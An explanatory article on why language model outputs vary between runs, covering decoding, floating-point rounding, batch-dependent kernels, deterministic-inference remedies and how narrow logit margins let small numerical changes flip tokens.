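# Seed variance and trajectory divergence as measures of reliability in language model decoding

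## Seeds, decoding and what it means for two runs to diverge

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a procedure called the decoder picks one, and the program appends it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can produce different text in two runs, often because someone deliberately set the decoder to pick at random, but sometimes unintentionally, because the hardware rounded its arithmetic slightly differently the second time.

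Developers and evaluators count differences between runs and often treat the count as a measure of reliability. It is not obvious what the count measures, because a divergence can show different things about the model depending on how it arose. This section therefore begins with how runs diverge.

### From hidden state to token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which every token position carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, that layer after layer updates. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, set out the step from there to a token. The model takes the hidden state $h$ at the last position and compares it with a learned vector $w_i$ for each token $i$:

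$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is a learned offset. The $z_i$ are the logits, raw scores that can be negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user controls; $T=1$ leaves the logits as they are.

This example uses three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0, although real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At $T=1$ the exponentials are 7.389, 6.686 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, here 0.1. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the margin determines the odds of A against B, which are $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105 to 1.

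Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit. It picks A here just as it would if the margin were 10, so the text it produces doesn't show how small the margin was.

Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. The usual method lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, so that A covers the interval from 0 to 0.490, B the interval from 0.490 to 0.934, and C the rest. The program then draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it, so 0.30 gives A and 0.70 gives B. The draws come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The seed is the number that starts the generator, and the same seed gives the same series of draws.

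Temperature changes the odds, but it has less effect on a near-tie. At $T=0.5$ the three probabilities are 0.544, 0.446 and 0.010; at $T=2$ they are 0.431, 0.410 and 0.159. Halving the temperature nearly eliminates C but barely changes B's probability, which stays above 1% until $T$ falls to about 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, A's probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at zero, so programs that accept a temperature of zero usually switch to greedy decoding.

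Top-p truncation removes the tail of the distribution. The decoder keeps the smallest set of most-probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$, discards the rest and rescales. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method as nucleus sampling, to remedy the poor text that comes from sampling the whole vocabulary. With $p=0.9$, the decoder keeps A and B, which together hold 0.934, and discards C. A and B are still nearly tied after rescaling, with probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475.

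Each token the decoder picks becomes part of the input for the next step. Earlier text affects the new position through attention. The model computes a query vector for the new position, compares it with a key vector for each earlier position, and uses the resulting weights to average the earlier positions' value vectors. The keys and values of earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, so programs store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache speeds up decoding, but it also preserves numerical errors, so a small rounding error in the keys at step 5 is still in memory at step 500.

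A run's trajectory is the sequence of tokens it produces, together with the internal states behind them. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that 20 steps with a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences, so trajectories have plenty of room to separate. A flip is a step at which two runs with identical text so far choose different tokens, and the position of that first differing token is the first divergence. After that, the two runs work from different text, so their tokens at each position are no longer directly comparable.

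### Number formats and rounding

All of this arithmetic uses formats with a limited number of bits. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trade-off between the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. Exponent bits determine how large or small a number can get, and mantissa bits determine how close together neighbouring numbers can be. BF16 gives up some of FP16's precision for a wider range. FP32, with twice the bits, has the range of BF16 and far more precision than either 16-bit format.

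| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | Stored value of 1.00012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 1 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 1 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | 1.00012004 |

Rounding moves any result that falls between two representable numbers onto one of them, normally the nearer. The spacing between representable numbers doubles at every power of two. Between 1 and 2, a BF16 step is 1/128, so B's logit of 1.9 becomes 1.8984, which is harmless. Adding 18 to all three logits in the example does not change the softmax probabilities, but it moves the top logits into the range between 16 and 32, where a step is 0.125, more than the entire margin.

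*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two greedy BF16 runs on the same question that agreed until one continued with "know" and the other with "have". In the first run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, which implies a logit margin of 0.125. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The other listed candidates all rose by roughly 6% of their value between the runs, as "have" did. This pattern would appear if the logit of "know" had dropped by one BF16 step and no other logit had changed. This is an inference from the printed percentages, but the fit is close.

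Coarser rounding does not necessarily make answers worse. Qi and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each competition mathematics question 32 times in each of the three formats. With the longer of two token limits, its average score on the AMC 2023 problems was 62.35 in BF16, 63.10 in FP16 and 62.42 in FP32.

### What can differ between two runs of one prompt

Hydari and Iqbal prove that a sampled run is repeatable in principle. If two copies of a model have the same text so far and random number generators in the same state, both compute the same probabilities and draw the same random number $u$, so both pick the same token. After each copy appends that token, the texts still match, and the same argument applies to the next step. The proof assumes that equal texts give equal logits, which can fail on real hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism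 Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the same weights and prompt can produce different greedy text with another type of GPU, another number of GPUs or another batch size (the number of requests that the hardware processes together).

Seed variance is the spread in outcomes when the seed changes and the model, prompt and numerics stay fixed. "Numerics" covers the number format, the hardware and the order of operations. Numerical variance is the spread when only the numerics change. Greedy decoding is the simplest setting for measuring numerical variance, because it makes no random draws and the seed therefore has no effect.

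The seed and the order of computation often both vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues point out that the standard deviation from repeated sampling then combines the model's own uncertainty with an effect of finite precision, so attributing all of it to the model overestimates the model's uncertainty. They also note that a different order of computation can change the sequence of random numbers, so fixing the seed may not separate the two cleanly.

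Users of hosted models have limited control over any of this. OpenAI's guide *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort" and says outputs "will mostly be identical" when the seed, the request settings and the fingerprint (a code that identifies the server configuration) are the same. The seed parameter may also be going away. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, describes it as deprecated in one interface and absent from the newer one, though a forum post is weak evidence about company policy. People who run their own models can get more reproducible outputs, but may have to accept slower ones. According to the *Reproducibility* page for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, vLLM does not guarantee reproducibility by default, in order to run faster. With the right settings it does, but only on the same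 hardware and the same software version.

Rewording the prompt is a different test from rerunning it. Rewording changes the input, so the model computes a different distribution even with perfect arithmetic, and a different answer may be reasonable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures consistency with repeated runs under identical conditions and robustness with paraphrased prompts. Its robustness score is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

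A model can give much the same output each time it runs one prompt, yet a very different output when the prompt changes slightly. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a fixed table of gene statistics and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts with slightly different emphasis. She measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The overlap between the two prompts was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3, and she reports that the lists shifted even where each prompt gave highly stable lists across runs. One prompt stressed statistical significance and the other effect size, so some of the shift may be due to the models following the instructions.

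### Replay, stability, consistency, correctness

People use "reliable", "stable" and "deterministic" for at least four properties, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence of another.

- Exact replay: rerunning a recorded configuration gives identical tokens.
- Stability under a small perturbation: a small numerical change to the model's internal values, from rounding or from an experimenter who injects it, leaves the tokens as they were.
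- Consistency across seeds: runs with different seeds reach the same answer, possibly in different words.
- Correctness: the answer is right.

A run can replay identically and still be unstable, meaning that a small change in hidden states or logits would change its output. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) replayed calls from a greedy five-agent discussion and got identical tokens in all 1,280 checks. When they displaced hidden states at low-margin positions, the text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. In the three-token example, greedy decoding would likewise return A on every replay, but a shift of just over 0.1 in one logit would change the output to B.

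Greedy decoding also passes any test of consistency across seeds, because it never uses the seed. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero and sees the same answer under 20 seeds therefore cannot conclude that the model is sure of it. The model could still be giving B a probability of 0.444.

Correctness is the only one of the four that needs an external reference, and consistency is a poor substitute for it. Riasat compared three models' lists with those from DESeq2, a standard statistics program. On a borderline selection task, each model repeated its own list in all ten runs, which gave it a perfect consistency score. Agreement with DESeq2 was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude. This is one dataset, and DESeq2 is more a baseline than biological truth, but identical consistency scores cannot distinguish a model that matches the reference from one that does not.

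Other comparisons also suggest that consistency and accuracy need to be measured separately. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested two systems on legal documents. Each repeated the same label on 28 of 30 targets, but five of those labels were wrong for one system and six for the other. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) ran multiple-choice benchmarks ten times. Each model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but models with almost equal accuracy differed widely in how often they gave the same answer to the same question.

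Consistency still carries some information about correctness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 agent runs, the consistent runs were more often correct overall. The relationship reversed on hard questions, where 52 of 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in a form the scorer did not recognise, which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Hard questions were also defined as those the models got right less than 40% of the time on average, so the high error rate among consistent cases partly follows from that definition. Even so, agreement between runs offered little protection against error on the questions where a user would most want it.

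Rabanser and colleagues use a formula that separates consistency from accuracy. They run each task several times, take the success rate $\hat{p}$ and score consistency as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Comparing the outputs of two runs is not enough to tell whether the distribution behind them has changed. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against treating identical output as the default goal and propose "distributional reproducibility" instead, meaning that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same even when individual outputs do not. In the three-token example, two runs that sample this step with independent seeds pick different tokens with probability $1 - (0.490^2 + 0.444^2 + 0.066^2)$, about 56%, even though the model is the same in both. If rounding moves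 B's logit from 1.9 to 1.95 in one of two greedy runs, the distribution changes but both runs still print A. Whether either event makes an outcome worse depends on where A and B lead. They could be two ways of opening the same correct sentence, or the first tokens of "approve" and "deny".

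## Where small numerical differences come from

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so rounding alone does not make two runs differ. If B's logit is 1.9 in one run and 1.95 in the next, something about the calculation has changed, usually the order of the additions.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Yuan and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next representable number after 1 is 1.0078, so a result between the two rounds down to 1 if it is below 1.0039 and up to 1.0078 if it is above.

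- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. This applies to BF16, FP16 and FP32. Even in FP32, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders can give slightly different totals. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He summed four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although the exact sum is zero.

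A logit $w_i \cdot h$ is a long sum of this kind, with one term for each number in the hidden state, often several thousand. Every earlier layer contains similar sums. A reduction is an operation that combines many numbers into one. The main reductions in a transformer are matrix multiplication, attention, and RMSNorm, a rescaling step that uses the average of the squared numbers in the hidden state.

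A GPU (the processor that runs most language models) has many cores, and it carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. To keep the cores busy, a kernel may split a long sum into parts, have a different core add up each part, and then add the partial totals. Splitting the sum into four parts groups the additions differently from splitting it into two, so the last bits of the result can differ. This difference carries through the later layers and slightly shifts the logits. Kernels usually keep their running totals in FP32 and round to BF16 when they store the result, so most discrepancies are smaller than in the three-number example. However, the final rounding can still turn a tiny difference into a full BF16 step.

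Yuan and colleagues ran the same greedy prompts under different hardware settings and measured how much the probability of the most likely token varied at each position before the runs diverged. The standard deviation averaged about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16 and less than 0.1 in FP16. Whether a shift of that size changes the chosen token depends on the margin between the two most probable tokens.

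### Server load and the batch

Thinking Machines Lab's post argues against a popular explanation for the changing order, which is that GPU cores finish at unpredictable times and the kernel adds their partial totals as they arrive. The post calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, and the passage it quotes as an example also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. Adding totals in order of arrival requires an instruction called an atomic add. According to the post, the forward pass of a language model (the calculation from the text to the logits) normally contains no atomic adds. In a simple test described in the post, multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time.

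*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also states that forward-pass kernels do not use atomic adds for reductions, while *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) makes the weaker claim that atomic adds are "uncommon".

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences to batch size, which depends on how many users' requests happen to be in progress. Kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes because the fastest way to use the cores depends on the amount of work. In its post, the lab demonstrates this by multiplying a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row should be equal, but they differ by as much as 1,669. The demonstration exaggerates the effect because it sums products as large as a million that mostly cancel.

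A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant. The server is still deterministic in the sense that the same requests, batched in the same way, give the same outputs. However, a user does not control the other requests, so they can get different outputs for the same request.

In the post's main experiment, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions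 were identical.

That first divergence accounts for few of the differences. At most 8 of the 80 distinct completions can come from the eight "New York City" runs, so the other 992 runs must have diverged again later, into at least 72 texts. Since no completion had more than 7.8% of the runs, two runs picked at random would differ more than 92% of the time. These differences don't mean that any answer was worse, and at the first divergence both continuations are true. The test also covered only one prompt on one model. The identical outputs after the change of kernels are good evidence that batch effects caused the variation in this system, but the post's claim that load is the main cause at nearly all hosted services is an extrapolation.

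In a broader test, reported in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding on 1,319 school mathematics problems in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. They ran the problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once, changing nothing else. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively.

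### What can change and who controls it

Operators, the people who run the server, have nearly all the control described below. *GYROval* (2026) says that hosted services currently offer users no guarantee of determinism, and quotes Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature 0, "results will not be fully deterministic".

Processing requests one at a time removes the variation caused by changing batch sizes, but it wastes most of the hardware's capacity. A less drastic option is to fix the batch size, which *CoRun* (2026) does by padding. This method relies on many standard kernels being position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result anywhere in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same.

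In mixture-of-experts models, a request's output can depend on the rest of the batch even with exact arithmetic. These models send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, if an implementation limits how many tokens an expert can take, other users' tokens can affect which experts a request gets. The Feynman test used a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, but this effect probably played no part, because changing the kernels was enough to make the outputs identical.

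**Number of GPUs.** Large models often spread each matrix over several GPUs, which then add their partial results in a step called all-reduce. Going from two GPUs to four changes how the additions are grouped. The all-reduce method matters even with a fixed number of GPUs. Gond and colleagues note that the common ring method adds in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch, whereas a tree method with fixed settings does not. Yuan and colleagues tested two types of GPU and found that token probabilities generally varied more with four GPUs than with two on one type, but often varied less on the other. An operator can choose and record the number of GPUs, although the available hardware may limit the choice.

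**GPU type.** Different GPUs have different circuits and often run different kernels. Yuan and colleagues found that probabilities varied slightly more on Nvidia's A100 than on its L40S. They suggest reasons for the difference but did not test them. An operator can stay with one type of GPU, but someone trying to reproduce a published result may not have access to the type originally used.

**Attention kernel.** When a model decodes one token at a time, the attention kernel compares a single query with the whole key-value cache, often splitting the cache among cores to save time. In the post's example, a kernel that uses four splits for a 1,000-position cache gives each core 250 positions. A different batch may change the number of splits and therefore their boundaries. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the splits instead of their number, which in this example could give three splits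 of 256 positions and one of 232. Operators can choose the attention kernel and often turn splitting off.

It is hard to predict from the code which implementation choices will change the numerical results. Xin and colleagues compared two versions of an attention kernel that differed only in the width of the blocks they processed, and 31 of 32 log-probabilities disagreed. They also compared 18 configurations of a mixture-of-experts kernel with the configuration that SGLang's deterministic mode uses, and all 18 matched its output exactly.

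A finer number format makes each rounding error smaller, but the order of addition can still vary. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. At least two of the 12 outputs differed on 99.6% of problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32 (the paper elsewhere gives 2.2% for FP32). Where outputs differed, they first diverged, on average, at about token 65 in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32. Operators can choose the format if they have enough memory.

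Quantization stores numbers in 8 bits or fewer, which saves memory but requires a scale factor to map the original values onto the small set of available ones. Xin and colleagues warn that some 8-bit systems compute one scale for the whole batch as they run. A large value in one request can then change the rounding for every request in the batch, even if the batch size and the order of addition stay the same. Operators can avoid this by using a separate scale for each token or fixing the scales in advance. The paper doesn't measure how often the problem changes outputs.

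**Cache reuse.** Servers often keep the keys and values from an earlier request and reuse them for a new request with the same opening. If an attention kernel processes positions in blocks of 32, it needs four blocks to handle 128 positions together. But if 80 positions are already cached and the kernel handles the 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks for the old positions and two for the new, so the sum is grouped differently. A repeated prompt can therefore give slightly different logits because its keys and values are already cached. An operator can avoid this by turning reuse off or by using a kernel that lays out old and new positions in the same way.

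### Remedies and what they cost

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for a request, whatever else is in the batch. They are slower because they give up the adjustments that make ordinary kernels fast at each batch size. The two major open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now offer them as an option. SGLang's deterministic mode, announced in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), builds on the Thinking Machines kernels, and vLLM's batch-invariant mode is similar. Xin and colleagues checked recent versions of both with up to 26 tests that changed the batch, the request's position in it or the use of the cache. Both modes passed with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. SGLang's standard mode failed 9 tests with the Llama model and 5 with the Qwen model.

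Those tests used greedy decoding. For sampling, SGLang also replaces the standard random draw, which can vary with the batch, with one that depends on the request's own seed. In Xin and colleagues' tests, this kept outputs the same when every request used plain temperature sampling, but the seeded outputs changed in all 20 cases where one other request in the batch was greedy or used top-p. So turning on the deterministic mode and fixing the seed may not make outputs reproducible on a server that handles requests with different sampling settings.

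Batch invariance also holds only while the hardware and software stay the same.

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast makes rounding errors smaller instead of fixing the order of operations. It stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, so that all the arithmetic runs in FP32. Ordinary FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and running time of BF16. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than ordinary FP32, but much of the extra running time presumably remains because the arithmetic is still in FP32. In tests across batch sizes and GPU counts, its outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems. LayerCast reduces differences between hardware setups, which batch-invariant kernels do not address, but it does not guarantee exact replay.

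LLM-42 lets the server make mistakes and then corrects them. It works as follows:

1. The server generates a run of tokens with its ordinary fast kernels.
2. A verifier recomputes those tokens together, always in a batch of the same size, padded if necessary, so that the order of addition never changes.
3. If the verifier gets the same tokens, the server releases them. If not, it keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the verifier's token at that point and generates the rest again.
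4. The verifier's keys and values replace the ones in the cache, which might otherwise carry small errors into later tokens.

This works because most tokens match. The server had to recompute 6.81% of tokens with a 32-token window and 46.41% with a 256-token window, because a mismatch discards everything after it. Only requests for deterministic output need verification, so the overhead depends on how many of them there are. LLM-42 cannot yet reuse cached text across requests or conversation turns.

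Detent, Xin and colleagues' own system, keeps fast kernels that are each batch-invariant and fixes in advance the values the server would otherwise use to choose between them. It has to be tuned for the expected traffic. In the worst mismatch they tested, running with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic took 4.17 times as long as running with settings tuned for the actual traffic.

| Remedy | Measured by | Test | Result |
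|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short outputs, 8B model, one GPU | 42 seconds, against 26 for standard vLLM |
| SGLang deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | Offline workloads, 8B model | 24% to 36% lower throughput |
| SGLang deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues | 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard time per token |
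| vLLM batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues | 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times the standard time per token |
| LLM-42 | Gond and colleagues | One of 11 requests deterministic, 8B model | 911 tokens per second, against 931 |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | 1.01 to 1.22 times the standard time per token |

These figures are hard to compare. The highest ratios for the vLLM and SGLang modes come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, and they appear in a paper that promotes a competing system. LLM-42's advantage may also have shrunk. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast on the newer version of SGLang they used as on the older one LLM-42's developers used. When they moved LLM-42 to the newer version, it was slower than Detent in every test with live traffic but slightly faster on some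 offline workloads.

The overhead may fall further if developers design for batch invariance from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model, describes purpose-built batch-invariant kernels whose overhead during decoding the company itself calls "negligible".

### Background temperature

People who cannot see inside a hosted service can still measure how much its outputs vary. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose expressing that variation as a temperature. Suppose a service runs at temperature zero in some environment $I$, meaning a particular combination of load, hardware and kernels. Its equivalent temperature $T_n(I)$ is the sampling temperature at which a system free of numerical noise would show about the same variation. The background temperature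 is the average over environments:

$$T_{bg} = \mathbb{E}_I[T_n(I)]$$

Outsiders can't get a noise-free copy of a commercial model, so the authors used small models on their own computers as references. They gave SmolLM3-3B 200 questions, 32 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and kept the first 32 tokens of each answer. For each question, they recorded the share of answers that were identical to the most common one. They then sent the same questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano 100 times each at temperature zero and looked for the reference temperature whose distribution of shares was closest to gpt-4.1-nano's.

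The best match was 0.05. It was 0.10 with Llama-3.2-3B as the reference, and the reported value is the average, 0.075. Estimates from only 30 of the questions were 0.065 for Google's gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for xAI's grok-3-mini and 0 for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.

The factor of two between the references is a serious problem for the measure. How much a model's output varies at a given temperature depends on its margins, and those differ between models. A service could get a high background temperature because its arithmetic is noisy or because its model often has near-ties, and the method doesn't distinguish between these causes.

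Rounding noise also behaves differently from sampling. At a temperature of 0.05, sampling in the three-token example would give B about 12% of the time, with an independent draw on each run. Rounding gives B only when it moves the logits by more than the 0.1 margin, which might happen every time at some batch sizes and never at others. A single temperature can therefore match the overall amount of variation without matching where or when it occurs.

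The estimate of zero for claude-sonnet-4 means only that 100 answers to each of 30 questions agreed for up to 32 tokens. The 1,000 Feynman completions would also have agreed over that length, since they did not diverge until token 103.

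## How a narrow margin lets a small difference change a token

Changing the batch size, kernel or number format often shifts the logits slightly, but most steps still give the same greedy token. Whether the token changes depends on the original gap between the top logits and how they moved relative to each other.

### The flip condition

Take two greedy runs with identical text so far. Let $z(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ in one run, $\hat{z}(v)$ its logit in the other, and $\Delta z(v) = \hat{z}(v) - z(v)$ the change. If $a$ is the top token in the first run, the second run picks a different token exactly when some rival $v$ ends up above $a$:

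$$z(v) + \Delta z(v) > z(a) + \Delta z(a)$$

Rearranging gives the flip condition:

$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(a) > z(a) - z(v)$$

The top token loses its place if a rival's score rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, prove this for cases without exact ties and describe it as a simple rearrangement. This condition applies only to greedy decoding, because under sampling a small change in the probabilities can change the token even when the margin is wide.

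In the three-token example, A, B and C have logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0. If A falls by 0.06 and B rises by 0.05, B gains 0.11 on A, which is more than the margin of 0.1, so the chosen token changes from A to B. If both rise by 5, the choice is still A. A token other than the runner-up can also replace A. If A and B both fall by 3 and C stays at 0, C has the highest logit and is chosen.

Nobody can know the changes without running both configurations, but a limit on their size is enough to rule out a flip. Suppose no logit changes by more than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the top token falls by $\varepsilon$ and a rival rises by $\varepsilon$, so no rival can gain more than $2\varepsilon$. Every rival starts at least the margin $m$ behind, so no flip can occur if

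$$m > 2\varepsilon$$

*FragileFlow* (2026) proves the same bound for classifiers. In the three-token example, the bound guarantees that A keeps the highest logit as long as every logit changes by less than 0.05.

The top token can stay the same even when the margin is below $2\varepsilon$, because both logits may move the same way or one may barely move. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a gap of 1, where the top logit can change by up to 0.7 and its rival by up to 0.2. The rival can gain at most 0.9 on the top logit, so it cannot overtake it, although twice the larger change is 1.4. The bound is also conservative because $\varepsilon$ has to cover the whole vocabulary. Du and colleagues note that the largest changes are usually in outlying tokens that are rarely among the top two.

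### A tie created by rounding

Suppose exact arithmetic would give the two leading tokens, P and Q, logits of 20.06 and 20.01. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so the nearest candidates are 20 and 20.125. Both logits are below the midpoint, 20.0625, so both round to 20.

FP16 numbers in this range are 1/64, or about 0.016, apart. P's logit becomes 20.0625 and Q's becomes 20.0156, so P stays ahead and the FP16 run picks it.

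In the BF16 run, P and Q tie exactly, so the program breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. If Q has the lower number, the runs diverge, because the FP16 run chooses P, which the model scores slightly higher. If P has the lower number, the runs agree by coincidence.

Rounding lowered P by 0.06 and Q by 0.01, so Q gained 0.05 on P, exactly the gap between them, and the two tied. The flip condition doesn't cover this case because it applies only when there are no ties. Ties are common in BF16 because two different logits can round to the same value. In this range, rounded logits can only differ by multiples of 0.125.

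### How often BF16 and FP16 diverge

Du and colleagues loaded the same models in BF16 and in FP16 and compared their greedy outputs on the same prompts. In the main experiments they ran one prompt at a time on Nvidia A10G GPUs and generated up to 256 tokens. They used 100 prompts each from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval and MBPP (both short programming tasks). Repeated runs within one format were identical bit for bit, so the differences between the BF16 and FP16 outputs came from the format.

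A single different token counts as a divergence. TinyLlama-1.1B, the small chat model studied most closely, had a divergence rate of 59% on GSM8K, 64% on HumanEval and 70% on MBPP. On GSM8K, the rates for the other models were 49% for Mistral-7B, 66% for OLMoE-1B-7B, 69% for Llama-3.2-3B, 82% for Qwen2.5-3B and 100% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The 100% figure seems to have a different cause from the others. In FP16, that model's internal values were unstable and sometimes not valid numbers. FP16's narrower range would explain this, though Du and colleagues do not establish the cause. The rates for the models without this problem run from 49% to 82%.

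Divergence usually started early. For models outside the Qwen family, the median first divergence was between tokens 34 and 50. About 44% of divergences came within the first 30 tokens, while a few came after token 200. For the DeepSeek model, the median was token 6. Of the 59 TinyLlama pairs that diverged on GSM8K, 24 ended at different lengths. The mean difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236.

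Longer outputs did not diverge more often. On 50 harder mathematics problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, TinyLlama diverged on 56% and Llama-3.2-3B on 70%, close to their GSM8K rates. This is surprising, because each extra token is another chance to diverge. Du and colleagues suggest that the rate had already levelled off, but the problems were also different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

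### The size of the change and the size of the margin

To estimate how much a typical logit changes, Du and colleagues treated all of TinyLlama's logit changes at one step as a single vector. Its length was about 4.63. Dividing by the square root of the vocabulary size, 32,000, gives a root-mean-square change of

$$\sigma_z = \frac{4.63}{\sqrt{32{,}000}} \approx 0.026$$

A flip depends on the difference between the changes in the top two logits. Each logit typically changed by 0.026, so if the changes were independent, their difference would typically be $\sqrt{2} \times 0.026$, or about 0.037. The measured differences were close to this, at 0.039 in diverging prompts and 0.036 in agreeing ones.

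The size of the numerical error therefore does not distinguish the two groups. The hidden states before the output layer, which turns them into logits, were also about as far apart in agreeing prompts (1.14) as in diverging ones (1.02).

At the first divergence, the margin was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 TinyLlama prompts that diverged. At comparison steps from prompts that agreed, the median margin was about 5.9. Two other analyses in the paper selected steps or measured margins differently. One gives margins of 0.039 and 5.73 for the two groups, and the other gives means of 0.015 and 3.93. In all three analyses, the margins in agreeing prompts are more than a hundred times as wide as those at the first divergence.

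Part of this contrast comes from how the steps were chosen. A first divergence is always a flip, whereas a random step usually has a wide margin, even in a prompt that diverges elsewhere. The comparison shows where flips happen, but not how often a narrow margin leads to one.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured batch effects by running fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and comparing the top token at 32,640 positions.

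| Margin | Positions | Flips | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 | 4.4% |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 4,297 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 to 1 | 11,402 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or more | 15,536 | 0 | 0% |

Tokens changed only at positions with the narrowest margins, and more than 95% of those positions kept their token. In a comparison of number formats, the standard deviation of the change in the margin was 0.084 in BF16, 0.011 in FP16 and 0.00001 in FP32. The token changed at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The standard deviation in BF16 is about eight times that in FP16, as expected because BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits and each bit halves the rounding error.

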